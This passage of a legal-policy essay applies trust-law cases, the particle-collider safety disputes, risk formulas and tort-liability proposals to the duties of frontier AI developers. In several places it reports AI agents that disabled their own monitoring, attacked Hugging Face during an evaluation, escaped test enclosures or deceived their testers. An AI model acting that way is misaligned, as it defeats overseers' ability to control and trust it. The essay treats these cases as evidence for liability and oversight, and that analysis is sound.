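The steward has to check whether the rival has trained a comparable model, how soon it could release it and what safeguards it uses, and he has to record the evidence before he decides. This will often be difficult, and Anthropic admits in the part of its policy on competitors that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation applies. The same secrecy that makes the industry's customs hard to establish also lets each company imagine that the others are less careful than they are. Where the evidence is poor, the steward should use a range of estimates and check whether the decision is still justified at the lower end.

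He also has to ask whether the danger has a shared cause. A board that relies on the 0.2 figure should have a written explanation, preferably from someone outside the company, of why the rival's model would fail in the same circumstances as the company's own.

If competition is the only reason for going ahead, the steward has to try to change the competitive conditions. A developer can publicly offer to wait if named rivals also wait, and let outside evaluators confirm that everyone has. The developer loses little if the rivals refuse, and if they accept, they can all avoid a risk that none of them wanted. An agreement that leaves out one close competitor may not last, and companies that agree to delay their products could face antitrust claims. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, through national regulation or, in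 the meantime, through independent auditors and standards bodies. A developer that cites its rivals' carelessness while lobbying against rules that would bind them all gives the public good reason to doubt its explanation.

The public also needs to know the full risk, not just the part that one company adds. If two developers each report 0.2 percentage points, a regulator who adds the figures will think the danger is 0.4%, when it is 2%. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to say so when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals when the risk across the industry is high, it must also publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison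 plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

That last requirement makes sense for any developer, because it puts the excuse before people who have the power to reject it. Those people should also ask which precautions competition prevents. A rival's progress might explain why a company can't spend another year on testing, but not why it lacks a classifier that would cost little and delay nothing. Similarly, a busy season would not have explained why nobody on the *Montrose* had fixed the radio.

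## Bartlett v. Barclays Bank and the higher care owed by experts

The tug owners could argue that they were no worse than their competitors, but that argument is weaker for someone who got the job by claiming to be better. An English court dealt with such a trustee in *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980).

The bank managed trusts as a business. One of its trusts owned 99% of the shares in a family's private company, whose directors invested the company's money in a speculative property development. According to Wilberforce Chambers, a group of English barristers, the bank accepted annual accounts and reports and did not ask for more. The development lost money, and the beneficiaries sued the bank.

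One issue in *Bartlett and Others v. Barclays Bank Trust Co. Ltd* (1980), according to ICLR's official law report, was whether a company that specializes in managing trusts owes a higher duty than an ordinary trustee. Mr Justice Brightman decided that it does. A professional trustee is liable if the trust loses money because the trustee fails to use the special care and skill it professes to have.

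He also held that a prudent businessman who owned nearly all of a company would not settle for the information that ordinary shareholders get. According to Ogier, an offshore law firm, a trustee with a controlling block of shares must act when the company's affairs are going wrong, and must use its powers to get information and decide whether to intervene. Lawyers now call this the "Bartlett duty", as Walkers' *Anti-Bartlett provisions and the trustee's duty when selling trust-held real estate* (2026) explains.

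The trustee can start by questioning the company's directors and replace them only if that fails. It doesn't have to run the company itself. But its duty is stricter than the oversight duty of Delaware directors, because beneficiaries need to prove only carelessness, not bad faith.

### Skill possessed and skill claimed

In the United States, section 2(f) of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires trustees with special skills to use them. The duty also applies to a trustee who was appointed in reliance on its claim to have such skills. Section 77 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts is nearly the same.

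In Britain, section 1 of the Trustee Act 2000 requires trustees to use reasonable care and skill, judged partly by any special knowledge or experience that the trustee has or "holds himself out as having". If someone acts as a trustee professionally, a court also considers what knowledge people could reasonably expect from someone in that business.

A retired surveyor who becomes trustee of her nephew's property must use her training even if she never mentions it. If she notices a crack in a wall that an amateur would miss, she can't ignore it. If a bank is appointed trustee because it advertised a team of surveyors, it can't later defend itself by showing that it didn't employ any.

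The American and British rules differ if the bank starts making the claim after its appointment. The claim wouldn't count under section 2(f), because nobody appointed the bank because of it, but it could count under the British Act.

### How a developer's statements could count against it

AI developers publish research on catastrophic risk, which is evidence of skill they possess, and they tell people that they are unusually fit to manage the danger. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed as a step toward selling shares to the public, describes the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, among other fields. KSL reports that the company also calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil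 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

Nobody appointed either company as humanity's trustee, so the rule in section 2(f) doesn't apply directly. But other people rely on what developers tell them. When California's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he wrote that he was "expressly and solely relying" on the company's information and representations. Those representations were mainly about structure, including who could halt a release. They are probably the closest this field has to a claim through which someone gained a position of trust.

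In an ordinary negligence suit, a court can also consider that a defendant knows more than most people. A company that has spent years studying how models deceive their testers would have trouble defending a test that a beginner might think adequate.

The same research could help to prove foreseeability. A plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm, and a developer's own paper may show that the developer did expect it. Like a red flag, the paper has to be fairly specific to count for much.

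OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents could disable their monitoring, and a month later it published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press. Both came after the July attack on Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen before that attack, but they would be much stronger evidence of what it could have foreseen before a second one. OpenAI has called the first attack a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reports, so it could hardly describe another as a surprise.

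### Whether this punishes candor

A developer might object that a plaintiff can't quote a rival that publishes nothing, and that if honesty about the danger creates liability, companies will stop being honest and the public will learn less.

Part of the answer is to treat a warning differently from a claim of competence. If a researcher writes that a model may deceive its testers, and an executive adds that the company can contain the model, only the executive's statement should raise the level of skill that a court expects, because the executive is asking people to trust the company. The researcher's warning may still show what the company knew.

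Staying silent also protects a developer less than it might expect. A trustee's skill counts even if she never advertises it, and a plaintiff can usually demand a company's internal test results. A jury would probably be harder on a developer that hid a known danger than on one that published it.

The developer's response to a finding should matter most. Suppose two companies each publish a finding that one test agent in 50 tries to leave its enclosure. The first then physically disconnects the machines before its next test, and the second changes nothing. The publication helps the first company by showing that it understood the problem and responded, and rightly hurts the second.

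This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company can also protect itself by never doing the research. American courts face a similar problem with repairs made after an accident. They generally don't let a plaintiff use such a repair to prove negligence, partly so that people aren't afraid to make repairs. A legislature could protect safety research in a similar way, but a complete ban on using it as evidence would exclude the best evidence against a developer that understood a danger and went ahead anyway. It would be better to let a court count prompt publication in the developer's favor.

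### When nobody has the skill

A developer who says that the necessary skill doesn't exist is harder to answer. Barclays could have hired a surveyor or asked the directors what they were building. If nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers, a court can't point to an expert whose methods the developer should have followed.

The law can still expect people not to start what they can't do safely. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she was doing her best. Competent drivers already exist, though, so an operation that no surgeon has ever performed is a closer comparison for a developer that risks everyone's life. Surgeons usually attempt such an operation on a patient who would otherwise die and who agrees after hearing the odds. The developer has no such agreement from the people it puts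 at risk, and most of them are not dying.

So when the company lacks skill, the duty becomes one of prudence. The steward has to know the limits of the company's abilities and keep its activities within them. That might mean training a smaller model, testing it on machines with no outside connection, or not publishing the weights.

A developer can fairly reply that somebody has to acquire the skill, and that nobody will without working on dangerous systems. This is a good argument for research in which a failure would be small and repairable. It is a weak argument for a release, and it fails if the research itself could cause permanent harm to everyone.

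If the developer tells investors that it is specially equipped to manage the danger, a court may hold it to that claim. The developer can't then consistently argue in court that nobody is equipped to manage it, and if it does, investors and the public may ask why it went ahead.

### What the bodies above OpenAI and Anthropic can do

Brightman's holding about control applies more naturally to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because each can choose most or all of the directors of the company below it. *Bartlett* is only an analogy, since neither is an English trustee with 99% of the shares. But under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors have accepted duties of loyalty and care to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

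OpenAI had to accept that memorandum, and the commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The Foundation kept a Safety and Security Committee, whose chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board. The table compares these powers with those of Anthropic's Trust, as described in its prospectus and in Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026).

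| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives their safety information. The Foundation can call on the company's research, models and staff. | Five days' notice of certain major transactions. No known right to test results. |
| What it can stop | The committee can halt a release, and the company needs its approval on safety and security. The Foundation can block a change of mission or a major sale. | No known power to halt a release. |
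| Whom it can replace | Every director of the company | The directors it elects, who are a majority |
| What it must consider | The mission | The mission, the stockholders and other people affected |
| Its own financial interest | About 26% of the company | None |

The committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors also have to ignore the stockholders' financial interests, which removes the legal reason for the sort of profitable but terrible gamble discussed under *Van Gorkom*.

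The committee has used this power. According to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), Kolter testified during Musk's suit that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He also said nobody had pushed back. The campaigners, who opposed the restructuring, find this encouraging but note that the public doesn't know which models he meant or why the committee wanted them delayed.

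The committee's power before release is less clear. The memorandum mentions oversight of "model development and deployment", but the only drastic remedy it specifies is halting the release of models or AI systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The committee's general right of approval might extend to a dangerous test or training run, but the contract that defines that right isn't public. It also isn't known whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes.

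Under *Bartlett*, a controller can't excuse itself by saying management didn't tell it. That excuse would be especially weak for the Foundation, because its board decides what staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs if the Foundation and the company disagree. Yet in September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee consists of part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organization. If the Foundation took that view of itself, it would be in much the same position as Barclays.

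The two boards also overlapped almost completely. At that time, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, although OpenAI had until late October 2026 to add a second. If the same people run the company and supervise it, they will be reviewing their own decisions.

### Anthropic's Trust

The Trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace directors who refuse to. Even a board majority may not be enough for every decision. When Fried and Reiter wrote, the Trust elected four of seven directors (57%), but some matters in a private agreement could require either a particular investor-elected director's vote or 61% of the board. The Trust's directors would then have needed at least one more vote.

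The Trust's lack of a formal right to see test results isn't a complete excuse for ignorance. Brightman expected the bank to use its power over the directors to get information. Anthropic's trustees could ask to see the safety test results before each major release, and remove the directors they elected if those directors refused to provide them.

The trustees would also need to understand the results. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first five trustees, left in 2024. The three trustees in January 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; and Richard Fontaine, who works on national security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If that's right, the trustees lack some of the expertise claimed for them in the prospectus, and they should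 hire people who have it.

A trust's terms can remove much of the Bartlett duty through anti-Bartlett clauses, which free a trustee from supervising a company the trust owns. Hong Kong's highest court upheld one that applied unless the trustee actually knew of dishonesty by the company's managers, according to IFC Review's *This epic saga of greed and great wealth gained and lost*. Farrer & Co's *Bullion in an unlocked room* explains that no clause can excuse a trustee who knows of dishonesty, because honesty is part of the "irreducible core" of a trust. These clauses appeal to founders who want to keep running their companies and to trustees who know little about the business.

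That may suit a family that doesn't want its trustee to interfere. But it would defeat the purpose of a trust meant to restrain an AI developer, since the trustees could lawfully avoid learning about a dangerous model as long as nobody was lying. The full agreement behind Anthropic's Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it contains such a clause.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

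Fried and Reiter call the people who run these bodies "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that they are "agents without principals", because they decide how much profit to give up for humanity but investors can't dismiss them. The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little because they give in to investors, founders and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, and so harm both the investors and their own mission.

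The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private for about two decades. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. American states sold Unilever's securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted.

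Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's brief dismissal of Altman. The dismissal nearly ruined the investors, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Fried doesn't think the 2025 restructuring solves the problem. He and Reiter prefer Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets a large majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. They concede that this power also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

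Two cases are a small sample, and they aren't very good tests of a safety body. Ben & Jerry's directors were pursuing a political cause, not assessing a danger, and OpenAI's old board did not give safety as its reason for dismissing Altman. Fried and Reiter write that they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. If Kolter's account is complete, his two delays are slight evidence on the other side, since a guardian used its power and the company survived.

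It isn't obvious that guardians should answer to people with money at stake. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, investors gained on average from a release that was terrible for society, so a guardian they could dismiss would have had a reason to approve it. Trust law generally tries to keep trustees from having a personal stake in their decisions, and relies on beneficiaries to sue careless trustees.

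Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's shares at close to $200 billion. If a six-month delay cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose $10 billion, ten times the minimum it had planned to give away in a year. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that having this much at stake may make the Foundation's directors less willing to sacrifice profit.

At Anthropic, the power to overrule the Trust seems to be moving from investors to insiders. Under the prospectus, the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters once the company is listed, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. Fried and Reiter estimated that each founder owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, worth about $7 billion. The trustees may therefore have to answer to people who could gain a great deal from a release, though those people chose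 to create the Trust.

It matters more whether somebody can enforce the guardians' duties on behalf of the people at risk. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can do so for OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the state's Department of Justice describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California can take a dispute over its memorandum to court in San Francisco, and it has since sued the Foundation on other grounds. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to police OpenAI effectively, and a small state office may well struggle to judge a frontier model.

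Anthropic's Trust isn't a charity, and no public official is known to have a similar role. Fried and Reiter note that groups of stockholders can enforce its terms if they have owned enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees let a reckless release go ahead because they never asked about it, the people with a known right to sue them would be investors, who might have profited from the release.

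## The Large Hadron Collider and judging a decision before its outcome

Anyone who sues a trustee for carelessness has to show that she was careless when she made the decision. Section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires courts to judge a trustee by the facts and circumstances at the time of her decision "and not by hindsight". The Texas Legislature enacted this section, which also appears in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Reviewing compliance* (1997). The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* adds that earning less than a financial index is not evidence of a breach.

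The rule is fair because a trustee can act only on what she knows or could find out. Suppose 100 trustees make the same sound investment, which has a 5% chance of losing half its value. About five of them will lose money, and a court that held them liable would be punishing bad luck, since they made the same decision as the others. The rule also means that a trustee who spends a widow's savings on lottery tickets is imprudent even if a ticket wins, though she will owe no damages because nobody has lost anything.

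It follows that all the evidence that counts already exists on the day of the decision, so a court could in principle judge the decision that day. Courts usually wait because it's cheaper. Most risky decisions turn out well, and if one doesn't, the injured person can sue. But waiting works only if somebody survives to sue and the defendant can pay, and a catastrophe could rule out both.

Physicists and their critics have already argued over how to judge a decision of this kind in advance, in a dispute about particle colliders.

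### Strange matter and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms together. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) recounts that a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask about black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that the machine could not credibly make one, but that it might make strangelets, tiny lumps of hypothetical "strange matter". The fear was that a strangelet would turn ordinary matter into more strange matter until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 meters across. Wilczek called that disaster "not plausible", but the press took it up.

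*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Glashow and Wilson on the conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to cause a disaster at RHIC. Strangelets would have to exist, which they considered conceivable, and form fairly stable lumps, which they considered unlikely. The strangelets would also need a negative charge, although theory strongly favors a positive one, and RHIC would have to be able to make them, which they called "exceedingly unlikely".

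The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) made black holes a more serious question. The European laboratory CERN built it near Geneva to collide protons at much higher energies than earlier colliders. In 2001 physicists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. Each would be far smaller than an atom, and most physicists expected it to vanish at once. Critics feared that one might instead settle inside the Earth and slowly grow.

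### Who wrote the safety reviews

The laboratories answered these fears with four main reviews.

| Review | Authors | Main argument | Later difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC, for Brookhaven, 1999 | Four physicists chosen at the director's request, including Wilczek | Theory and the Moon's survival rule out dangerous strangelets, and no foreseeable collider could make a black hole | Extra dimensions might let the LHC make black holes |
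| RHIC, by CERN theorists, 1999 | Three physicists at CERN | Cosmic rays have not caused a disaster | The authors misread what their own figures implied |
| LHC, 2003 | Six physicists, one of them at CERN | Black holes will evaporate | In 2004 a leading theorist called evaporation an open question |
| LHC, 2008 | Five physicists from CERN's theory division | Cosmic rays have not destroyed certain dense stars | A critic disputed the assumed size of the black holes |

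None of the four reviews was fully independent. The three CERN theorists who declared RHIC safe worked for a laboratory that planned similar collisions. CERN described the 2003 panel as independent, although one member worked there. The 2008 group relied on a long paper by Michelangelo Mangano, who was one of its members, and Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, to whom CERN had already granted a visiting post. Johnson remarks that a drug company would cause an enormous scandal if it brought a medicine to market on a review like this.

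The conclusions also became more confident as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". The 2008 group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then claimed that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The physicists had a stake in the answer, but they also had a very good argument. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) points out that some of these collisions have more energy than the LHC's. It estimates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on Earth. The Brookhaven team made a similar argument in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, citing cosmic-ray collisions with the Moon and collisions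 in interstellar space, whose products end up in new stars.

Giddings and Mangano noticed a weakness in the simple version of the cosmic-ray argument. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so any black hole it makes keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a black hole might remain on Earth. They therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields would slow incoming cosmic rays too much for a convincing comparison. They chose eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars should have trapped some and been destroyed long ago.

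This argument relies mainly on what has already happened, so it needs much less theory. It covers even dangers that nobody has thought of, as long as the natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones. White dwarfs are also better evidence than the Earth's survival, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The argument doesn't depend on black holes evaporating, so the LHC could destroy the Earth only if the theory of evaporation and the argument from the stars were both wrong.

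The argument still had gaps. Giddings and Mangano cited a single observational paper for five of the eight stars. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, objected that black holes smaller than the ones they had assumed might pass through a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered another of his objections within 19 days but had not answered this one when Johnson wrote.

The LHC then ran for years without a catastrophe. Under the rule against hindsight, that doesn't show that CERN decided carefully. It doesn't fully settle the scientific question either, because by Giddings and Mangano's calculation, a stable black hole might take as little as 300,000 years to consume the Earth if space has one extra dimension, and nobody would notice it in the first few decades.

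### Kent's criticism of "acceptable" risk

The reviewers made a different kind of mistake when they judged safety from their risk calculations. The CERN theorists had concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that their figures ruled out only a disaster very early in such a run. Johnson explains that the same figures were consistent with a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed at some point during the run.

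Under one set of assumptions, the Brookhaven team put the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 5,000 and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". A 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths. The 1 in 5,000 figure was an upper bound, not an estimate, and Kent acknowledged that his criticism did not weaken the theoretical case against strangelets. But physics can't show that a bound is comfortable, because that depends on how much danger people will accept and what they get in return.

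After Kent raised the problem, the team revised its bound to 1 in 50,000. Kent notes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the team also expressly declined, in the revised paper, to say what risk would be acceptable. The retreat was sensible, but it left no one in particular to answer that question.

The earlier limit of 0.02% (1 in 5,000) per decision keeps the total risk over 50 decisions to 1%. If the harm were human extinction, this limit would still allow an average of 1.6 million deaths per decision, based on 8 billion people alive.

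### The lawsuit in Hawaii

In 2008 Wagner and another man, Luis Sancho, sued several federal agencies and CERN in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the LHC (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, 2008). They argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions in advance, applied because the United States had helped to pay for the collider.

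Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008 because the American contribution was too small to bring the LHC under the statute. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

Wagner lost his appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). To have his case heard, he needed standing, which meant showing an injury that the defendants had caused and that a ruling in his favor could remedy. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the judges required a "credible threat of harm" and found that he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". Neither court took evidence on whether the collider could destroy the Earth. Wagner had to show that the threat was credible before he could get a hearing at which experts might have established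 whether it was.

Plaintiffs also failed in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because CERN has immunity under a treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

### Judging the reviewers

Johnson asks what a judge should do if such a case ever got past these obstacles. Under one American test for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship is sharply in his favor. The death of everyone on Earth clearly outweighs a delay for physicists, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge can't check the physics, and the two sides' experts will contradict each other. Judges often ask whether other scientists accept an expert's theory, but here those scientists want to run the machine.

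Cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve the judge's problem either. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, valued human extinction at $600 trillion, based on $50,000 per life, and put the chance that RHIC would cause it at 1 in 10 million a year. He calculated that the machine would do $100 million more harm than good. Johnson lowered the value of a life to $35,000 and raised the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million, which was no more of a guess than Posner's figure. These changes turned the net loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

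He therefore proposes that the judge examine the people who vouch for the machine's safety, by asking four questions:

1. Is the theory too new or unsettled to support the claim? The physicists' main argument against a black-hole disaster changed twice between Brookhaven's review in 1999 and CERN's in 2008.
2. How likely are ordinary mistakes? Before the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954, scientists left one reaction of lithium out of their model. They predicted an explosion of 5 megatons and got 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
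3. Does the group discourage doubt? John Ellis, a member of the 2008 group, called the critics "nuts". Francesco Calogero, a physicist who criticized the RHIC reviews, thanked several colleagues without naming them so that nobody would associate them with his views.
4. What do the reviewers stand to gain or lose?

A judge can investigate all four without learning particle physics, by reading internal messages and questioning staff under oath. The same questions would apply to an AI developer whose safety assessors own its shares.

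The method shows how far to trust the reviewers, but not whether the machine is dangerous. Mangano's employer, for example, has no bearing on whether white dwarfs exist. A hostile plaintiff could also raise these doubts about almost any difficult field, because the people who understand it usually work in it. Johnson takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the LHC. His questions are probably better grounds for ordering a new review by outsiders than for a permanent ban, since a review would delay the laboratory by some months and a ban would end the project.

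### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put part of this reasoning into a formula. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

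The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the stated risk is one in a billion, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. Then:

P(harm) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, roughly 1,000 times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would barely change if the expert lowered the stated risk to zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of the probability of a black-hole disaster as below 10⁻⁴⁰. We can learn almost nothing about the total risk from a number that small, because people make mistakes far more often than that.

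Estimates of how often published research contains errors vary widely. Ord and colleagues cite a retraction rate of more than 6 in 100,000 papers in a medical research database, which surely understates the error rate because authors rarely retract papers willingly. They also cite a study of two leading journals that found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

The formula doesn't give the risk if the argument is flawed, which is harder to estimate. A bridge will usually stand even if an engineer made a mistake in calculating its strength. Likewise, a flaw in the white-dwarf paper would not have made the LHC dangerous, so the right figure for the collider could be far below 1 in 1,000.

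A second safety argument can greatly reduce the total if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two arguments each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, both fail once in a million cases, and the second term falls from one in a million to one in a billion. If the same team made the same bad assumption in both, the second argument adds almost nothing.

### Why AI is harder in one way and easier in another

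A developer of frontier AI has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument. Frontier models do not occur in nature, so nobody can point to billions of years in which similar systems did no harm. The developer has to rely on tests and on theories of model behavior that are newer than the theory of black holes and change faster.

The second term of the formula therefore matters even more. Suppose a developer states a risk of 1 in a million, but its argument has a 1-in-10 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were flawed. The total risk is about 0.1%, five times the limit of 0.02%. Refining the stated figure would barely change that total, so the developer would gain much more by paying outsiders to look for flaws.

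*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is an option, people have to work with imprecise and disputed judgments. It also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could block anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. This reply answers the objection as long as some evidence supports those probabilities, since anyone can also claim a large one.

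Unlike the collider, AI produces near misses that developers can learn from. A black hole that destroys the Earth has no small, harmless version, but an AI agent can escape from a test and do only repairable damage. Each escape shows that an argument for containment was wrong. If three of a developer's last 20 containment arguments failed, it should assume about a 15% chance that the next one is flawed, unless it has since improved its methods. This count leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which are most likely with the models best able to hide what they do.

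### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. In an essay for Noema, he gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher. To deter such catastrophes, he wants courts to add punitive damages after smaller accidents, charging the developer for the uninsurable risk it took.

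Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in harm for which nobody could collect damages, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller, related accident. To make the company bear the $10 billion in expectation, a court would have to add $100 billion to the ordinary damages for that accident, because 10% of $100 billion is $10 billion. A board that thinks only of its stockholders would then have a reason to spend up to $10 billion on removing the danger, even though the company could never pay for the catastrophe.

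If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the charge would have to be $1 trillion, and at 0.1% it would be $10 trillion, which no developer could pay. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that often cause small accidents first, and does nothing about dangers that cause none.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, a question the judges in Hawaii never reached. It would have an actual accident to study, but the accident might frighten a jury into overestimating how dangerous the release had looked beforehand. If the jury put the chance at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the charge would rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

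In the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. He would make the charge depend heavily on how closely preventing one is linked to preventing the other. The charge would be small or zero if a model clumsily deleted a customer's files, but large if an agent disabled its own monitoring, because preventing that should also make a catastrophe less likely. His answer is reasonable, but it requires the court to estimate another quantity that nobody has measured. A charge of $100 billion would also give developers a strong motive to hide near misses, which are the best evidence they have.

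Weil's plan would require other changes in American law, under which an injured person must usually prove negligence and punitive damages are limited. He favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, as people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite do. Harvard College (2026), in its notice of a talk he gave in February, also lists compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would have a reason to inspect a model before its release, though none could cover human extinction.

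### Review before the act

Courts can sometimes stop a danger before it hurts anyone. In the 1940s a railroad in Kentucky sued to prevent a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountain might slide onto the tracks. The trial judge refused because an order would have cost the coal company a great deal and he thought a slide was unlikely to hit a train. A federal appeals court reversed him and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also shut down the railroad, since trains kill people too. Johnson, who relies on the case, admits that such orders are rare, partly because regulators usually deal with dangers of this kind first.

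If a statute required a developer to get a regulator's permission before a dangerous training run or release, no outsider would have to prove standing, the obstacle that defeated Wagner. The developer would have to present a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low, and the regulator could ask Johnson's questions about the people who wrote it. The decision wouldn't depend on anyone surviving a disaster or being able to pay for the damage.

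Prior review has serious drawbacks. It delays useful systems along with dangerous ones, and a regulator may know too little about a new model to judge it. Officials may also refuse too often, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely hear about a cure they delayed. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. An advantage of liability is that a developer must act on everything it knows, even if no official has thought to ask. Liability may well be the better tool for dangers that cause frequent small accidents, but only prior review can help when the first accident could be an irreversible catastrophe.

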